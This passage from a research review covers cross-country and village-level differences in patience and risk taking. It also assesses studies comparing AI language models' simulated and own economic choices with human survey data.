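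Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 published relationships. After they allowed for distance between countries and shared ancestry, six were compatible with no relationship. The 12 relationships concerned economic development and cultural values, so the result suggests that studies of patience and risk taking may have the same problem, but it does not test them directly. Most of the reanalysed relationships were also simple correlations, and the original articles often contained further evidence.

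### Differences between neighbouring villages

Similarity between neighbours also appears on a much smaller scale. Chowdhury, Puente-Beccar and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Patterns in the Formation of Economic Preferences*, studied nearly 6,000 children aged 6 to 16 in rural Bangladesh. They combined paid choices with survey questions and recorded the exact location of each home. Children who lived closer together were more alike in patience and risk taking, even after the team controlled for their parents' preferences, intelligence and income.

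Location explained a further 5 to 6 percentage points of the variation in patience, about as much as parents' preferences did. Similarity in patience fell most sharply at the edge of the village. Families in the area seldom move, so this similarity is unlikely to result from patient families settling near one another.

Floods and other shared disasters explained only a small part of these local patterns. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that schools, role models and local institutions may matter too. Their data come from only one country, so they cannot show what makes nations differ. But their results are a problem for any theory that treats a nation as uniform. Neighbouring villages usually share a climate and a grammar, so these are unlikely to explain the differences between them.

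### Which explanations hold up best?

Bertermann's explanation is the least exposed to the problem of related countries, because he compares people of different ages within each country. But a debt crisis can hit a whole region in the same year, so the 76 countries may provide fewer separate crises than it seems.

Galor and Özak's comparison of countries is more vulnerable because they controlled for latitude and continent, and these controls left many false relationships in the simulations. Their comparisons of regions within countries and of immigrants' children are stronger evidence. But the children's parents come from countries that are related to one another, so children whose parents came from neighbouring countries are not independent tests of the theory.

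Chen's theory did poorly in a test that accounted for how languages are related. The cushion hypothesis and the climatic theory of loss aversion are harder to judge. The most useful new evidence on both would come from offering gambles with real losses to people in the same country who differ in family support or ancestry.

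## Comparing the answers of AI models with the human data

AI language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can answer most of the questions in these surveys. Researchers compare their answers with the human data for two purposes. Some ask a model to answer as a particular person, such as a 40-year-old woman in Nairobi, to find out whether simulated respondents could replace real ones. Others give the model no role and measure how cautious its own answers are, because many people now ask models for advice about money, work and health. A model's skill at imitating people implies little about how cautious its own answers are, since a model that imitated every nation perfectly could still give everyone overcautious advice.

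### A virtual Global Preference Survey

The most direct comparison with the GPS is *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*. The researchers described about 70,000 of the original respondents, from 74 countries, to a model, giving each person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated mathematical skill. The model then answered the GPS staircase questions and self-ratings as that person, normally in the local language. It received each question separately, with no record of its earlier answers, whereas the human respondents could remember theirs.

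The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o mini was tested twice, once in local languages and once in English, which makes eight sets of answers. The team collected them between August 2024 and October 2025, so all the models are now several generations old.

The table compares some of the models' results with those of the real respondents. The first three rows give differences in scores between people in the same country, and the last three give correlations between national averages.

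| Result | Real people | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini (local) | GPT-4o mini (English) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking, woman instead of man | −0.18 | −0.35 | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.31 |
| Risk taking, one more point of mathematical skill | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Patience, woman instead of man | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
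| Patience and log GDP per person | 0.63 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Patience and individualism | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Risk taking and family ties | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The models usually got the direction of individual differences in risk taking right, but they greatly exaggerated the effect of mathematical skill. This is likely because a simulated person consists of little more than the description given to the model. Real people of the same age, gender and skill still differ in risk taking for many other reasons, so skill explains less of the variation.

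Simulated and real scores were positively correlated within almost every country, but the relationship was weak. On average, people whose simulated score was one point higher had a real score only 0.21 points higher for risk taking and 0.07 points higher for patience. If the team standardised the simulated scores as the GPS does, the simulations account for about 4.5% of the variation in risk taking and 0.5% in patience. Nationality alone accounts for 9.0% and 13.5%, although this comparison slightly favours nationality because it uses averages from the survey itself.

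When the team held age, gender and mathematical skill constant, the two figures fell to 0.03 and −0.02. The simulated answers therefore add almost nothing to a prediction based on those three traits alone.

#### National averages

The simulations did worse at the country level. The team listed 35 published relationships between countries' average preferences and other national characteristics, and counted a success if a model's answers gave a relationship in the same direction that was significant at the 10% level. GPT-4o reproduced 13, and GPT-4o mini in local languages reproduced only one. The eight sets of answers together had 53 successes out of a possible 280, compared with about 14 expected by chance. (The team's table gives a total of 58, but its columns add up to 53.)

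When the team divided each country's simulated respondents into two random halves, the two sets of national averages correlated at 0.99, slightly higher than for real people. The models' national averages are thus very precise but often wrong, and a larger simulated sample would not make them more accurate. The models also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is right.

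The models came closer to the real answers in richer countries. The average error in individual scores is about 0.05 points smaller for each 2.7-fold increase in GDP per person, so it would be about 0.15 points smaller in a country 20 times as rich as another. The number of internet users made little difference, which suggests that the amount of text from a country is not the most important factor. The team concludes that simulated respondents cannot replace representative surveys but may help researchers generate hypotheses and test a questionnaire before using it.

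### Lottery choices in four cities

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used lottery choices from four earlier surveys, with 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 145 in Nanjing and 101 male taxi drivers in Dhaka. GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, received each participant's age, gender, education, income and city, and made the same nine or ten choices. The table gives the estimated risk aversion parameter r, where 0 is risk neutral.

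| City | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

According to the paper's abstract, both models are more risk averse than people. That holds for seven of the eight comparisons, but in Hong Kong o1-mini was less risk averse than the human participants. One lottery there paid 2,000 or 50 with equal odds, an average of 1,025. The estimates imply that it is worth about 470 to the human participants, 130 to GPT-4o and 660 to o1-mini.

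Song and colleagues consider o1-mini the better simulator because its values are mostly closer to the human ones. But GPT-4o puts the four cities in the same order as the human data, while o1-mini puts Dhaka first and Hong Kong third. A random order would match the human one only one time in 24. Even so, the match is weak evidence that GPT-4o's answers reflect anything about the cities, because the lotteries in Dhaka and Nanjing differed from those in Sydney and Hong Kong, and the choice of lotteries can affect r.

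The prompt also told the models to focus on the difference in expected value between the options, an instruction the original surveys probably didn't include. A model that followed it exactly would be risk neutral, so the instruction can't explain why the models were so cautious. But it does mean that the models and the people were answering slightly different questions.

### Does the language of the prompt matter?

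Song and colleagues found that switching from English to Chinese moved both models further from the human values in both Chinese cities. Most of these shifts were small, but GPT-4o's r for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95. On Holt and Laury's price list, which the Nanjing survey used, someone with the average r of the real participants would switch to the riskier option in row 5. GPT-4o's values imply switching in row 6 in English and row 8 in Chinese. Song and colleagues suspect that models trained mostly on English text miss some of the cultural cues in Chinese.

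The virtual GPS seems to support this, because GPT-4o mini reproduced seven of the 35 national relationships in English and only one in local languages. However, a programming error in the local-language version made the script treat every self-rating of 0 as missing and repeat the question until the model gave another number. The team corrected the error before running the English version, so the two versions differ in more than language.

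Goli and Singh (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in several languages to choose between earlier and later payments. Both models were less patient than people. They were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which allow the present tense for future events, as Keith Chen's theory of grammar and saving would predict. Real people were also more patient in countries with such languages, but none of the eight sets of simulated answers in the virtual GPS reproduced this pattern, and three showed a significant relationship in the opposite direction. But the simulated respondents also differed in nationality, which could have hidden an effect of grammar.

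### Models answering for themselves

#### Choosing between investments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models, without assigning them a role, to choose between investments. In one example, option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The model replies only "A" or "B".

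A language model gives every possible next word a score, and a random draw then selects the word. If the scores for A and B are u_A and u_B, the odds of B are

P(B) / P(A) = exp((u_B − u_A) / τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the draw is. If B's score is 1 higher and τ is 1, the model picks B over A 73% of the time. With τ = 0.5, it does so 88% of the time. Economists use the same formula for human choices, but they have to infer the scores from what people choose. Buchanan and Foster could read them directly in models whose inner workings are public. For the others, they estimated the preferences from repeated choices.

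All twelve models were risk averse, though how much varied between companies. They ranked investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in every respect. But the strength of their preferences depended on details that should not matter, such as an option's position in the list or the presence of a third option that was clearly worse than one of the other two. Such details can change which option a model chooses when two are almost equally attractive.

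The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so these results may not apply to models that reason before they answer. Buchanan and Foster also trained a public model to match chosen levels of risk aversion, and it matched them closely. A model's attitude to risk therefore depends partly on its developer's choices and may change in the next version.

#### Small stakes and large stakes

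*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models that six companies released between January 2025 and July 2026, and kept the 29 that passed tests of competence and consistency. The human comparison group was 547 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States, recruited online in September 2026.

The people chose between sure amounts and a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of 10 dollars, and one in ten received a bonus based on a randomly selected choice. On average, they valued the lotteries at 41 cents less than their average payoff, while the models valued them at only 18 cents less. Many models treat such questions as arithmetic problems, and 14 of the 29 scored the same as someone who always picks the option with the higher average payoff. That score is 17 cents below the average payoff rather than equal to it because the sure amounts rise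 in whole dollars.

The models became cautious when the prizes were large. With prizes from 1,000 dollars to a billion, they valued the lotteries on average 32% below the average payoff, ranging from 5% for Grok 4.3 to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fish and colleagues found that amounts of at least 1,000 dollars were needed to reveal differences between models. But the GPS gamble pays 300 euros and most of INTRA's gain lotteries pay no more than 100 dollars, so current models' answers to the original survey questions might only show that the models can calculate the average payoff.

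#### Are larger and newer models more human-like?

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen classic psychology questions to twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Bini and colleagues counted an answer as human-like if it was irrational in the same way as the most common human answer in earlier research.

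Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small but newer Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, larger and newer models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

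Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs. Memorized text could also explain both patterns. Textbooks give the correct answers to probability questions, but when they discuss Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries, they describe what most people choose. A larger model that has memorized more textbooks would therefore give more rational answers to questions about beliefs and more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

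Bini and colleagues began their study in 2023 and tested models from that time, so the trend may not have continued since. The much newer models that Fish and colleagues tested often calculated average payoffs when the stakes were small, which is not how most people choose. But the two studies used different questions, so comparing them does not show that models have become less human-like.

Asking a model to think like a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues also tried to change models' choices by rewording the problem, assigning a persona or altering the model's internal state. If a few words of instruction can shift the answers, the results of a study that uses a single prompt may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

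#### Safety training and caution

Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, which may also make them cautious about money. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng examined 50 models and found that this kind of training increases risk aversion, which could help explain the caution that Buchanan and Foster found in every model. But the training cannot have the same effect on every measure, because Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than the average person on a survey about risky activities, yet valued the large lotteries at 43% below their average payoff.

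### Do survey answers predict a model's advice?

The survey, DOSPERT, has 30 items that ask how likely someone would be to do things such as take a skydiving class. Fish and colleagues tested whether a model's answers predict something useful, even though such questions seem absurd for a model, which cannot skydive.

The researchers asked 254 people to describe two risky decisions from their own lives, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. Each person then compared two replies, one from Grok 4.20, which tends to give bold advice, and one from the more cautious GPT-5.6 Terra. The 29 models judged the same pairs of replies. The table shows how well DOSPERT scores, which run from 1 to 7, predicted preference for Grok's reply, measured on a scale from −2 to 2.

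| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in preference per DOSPERT point | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Share of variation explained | 1.7% | 27.8% |

The choices between small lotteries and sure amounts did not predict these preferences in either group. This resembles the earlier finding that people's self-ratings and paid choices largely measure different things. Models with higher DOSPERT scores also gave riskier advice when they wrote their own replies, but people with higher scores did not.

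Fish and colleagues conclude that surveys designed for people predict models' behaviour even better than people's. Measurement error probably explains part of the difference, because each person judged replies to only two dilemmas, once, while each model judged replies to 508 dilemmas three times.

The 29 models are also not independent cases, because ten come from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic, and models from one company tend to resemble one another, much as neighbouring countries do. The paper lists every model's scores, so models can be compared within each company. When they are, the change in preference per DOSPERT point falls from 0.53 to about 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.22. Most of the evidence for this result therefore comes from differences between companies, such as the high scores of Anthropic's models on both measures. The estimated link with the advice that models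 write is larger within companies (about 0.69) than across all models (about 0.46), but the within-company figure has a standard error of about 0.4.

The study includes a second survey, which Fish and colleagues describe as 53 questions related to risk. They cite the GPS as its source, but the GPS measures risk taking with only one staircase and one self-rating. The paper does not list the 53 questions, though some may come from the longer set of candidates that Falk and colleagues tested in Bonn. The resulting score is not the GPS risk score, so it is not comparable with the GPS averages of countries.

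### What makes a comparison fair

#### The same questions

In Fish and colleagues' experiment, people chose lotteries for themselves and could win money, while the models were asked to advise someone else on the same lotteries. Many people would take a gamble that they would not recommend to a stranger, so a difference between the two groups may come from the wording. There is also no obvious way to pay a model, and Fish and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a model's answers are more like real or hypothetical choices. Comparing models with people who made hypothetical choices at least avoids giving only one side a financial incentive.

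The position of an option can affect a model's answer, so researchers should also vary the order of the options and the wording of the prompt. Fish and colleagues reversed the options in half of their lottery questions and repeated the main tests with two other prompts.

#### A named population

Calling a model "human-like" means little unless the researcher says which humans. A model that requires a possible gain of 200 dollars to risk losing 100 would match INTRA's average ratio of 2 across countries, but it would be much less loss averse than people in Georgia (7.5) and more loss averse than people in Luxembourg (around 1). Fish and colleagues compared models with English speakers from two rich countries, so their finding that models are slightly more risk averse than people may not hold elsewhere.

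Falk and colleagues found that preferences vary more within countries than between them, so a single country's average is not a good standard for individuals.

#### The spread of answers as well as the average

The models in Fish and colleagues' study differed from one another much less than the people did.

| Measure | People: average | People: standard deviation | Models: average | Models: standard deviation |
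|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSPERT, from 1 to 7 | 3.03 | 0.72 | 2.67 | 0.31 |
| Value of a 10-dollar lottery minus its average payoff | −0.41 dollars | 1.59 dollars | −0.18 dollars | 0.16 dollars |
| Preference for the riskier reply, from −2 to 2 | −0.45 | 0.96 | −1.35 | 0.31 |

Some of this gap arises because the models' scores are averages of repeated answers and because the team had removed inconsistent models. But an earlier study had a similar result. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT to divide a budget between options involving risk, time, other people and food. Its choices were more consistent and varied less than those of people in a parallel experiment.

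A comparison of typical answers can hide how much people's answers vary. In the 2019 replication of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, 47% of people's pairs of answers violated expected utility theory in the predicted direction. A model that shows such a violation every time would count as perfectly human-like in Bini and colleagues' scheme, although about half of the human pairs did not show one.

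The way researchers process the answers can narrow the spread further. Song and colleagues simulated every choice three times and kept the majority answer. If a model picks the safe option 80% of the time, the majority answer will be the safe option about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Their charts of risk attitudes also need caution. The researchers estimated each person's r from age, gender, education and income, so the charts don't show differences between people who are alike in these respects.

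#### Questions the model has not read

Fish and colleagues consider it almost certain that DOSPERT is in the models' training data. Kahneman and Tversky's problems and Holt and Laury's price list are almost certainly there too, because economists have discussed them for decades. A model may therefore repeat a published result instead of making a choice. Changing the amounts makes recall harder, but the changes should be modest, since models answer differently when the stakes are much larger.

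A model can fail to reproduce a study's findings even if its training data describes them. Falk and colleagues published the link between patience and national income in 2018, but the answers of most models in the virtual GPS did not show this link when the models responded as individual respondents.

Recall is a particular worry for loss aversion, because the rule that losses weigh about twice as much as gains is so famous. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) cites studies in which models show loss aversion like that of people, and others in which they are more rational or less consistent. But a model that requires a possible gain of 200 dollars to risk losing 100 may be repeating the rule from its training data. The pooled human average of 1.955 is so close to the rule that a match with it is weak evidence of human-like loss aversion. The lotteries in the virtual GPS and in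 the studies by Song and Fish and their colleagues cannot test for loss aversion, because none of them includes a possible loss.

INTRA's mixed gambles would allow a better test, because the scores of its 53 countries are much less well known than the overall average. Researchers could ask a model to answer as students from each country. If its answers were about 200 dollars for every country, they would probably be based on the textbook figure.

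The safest method is to use human data that did not exist when the developers trained the model. Fish and colleagues did this with the dilemmas, which participants wrote after the release of all 54 models.
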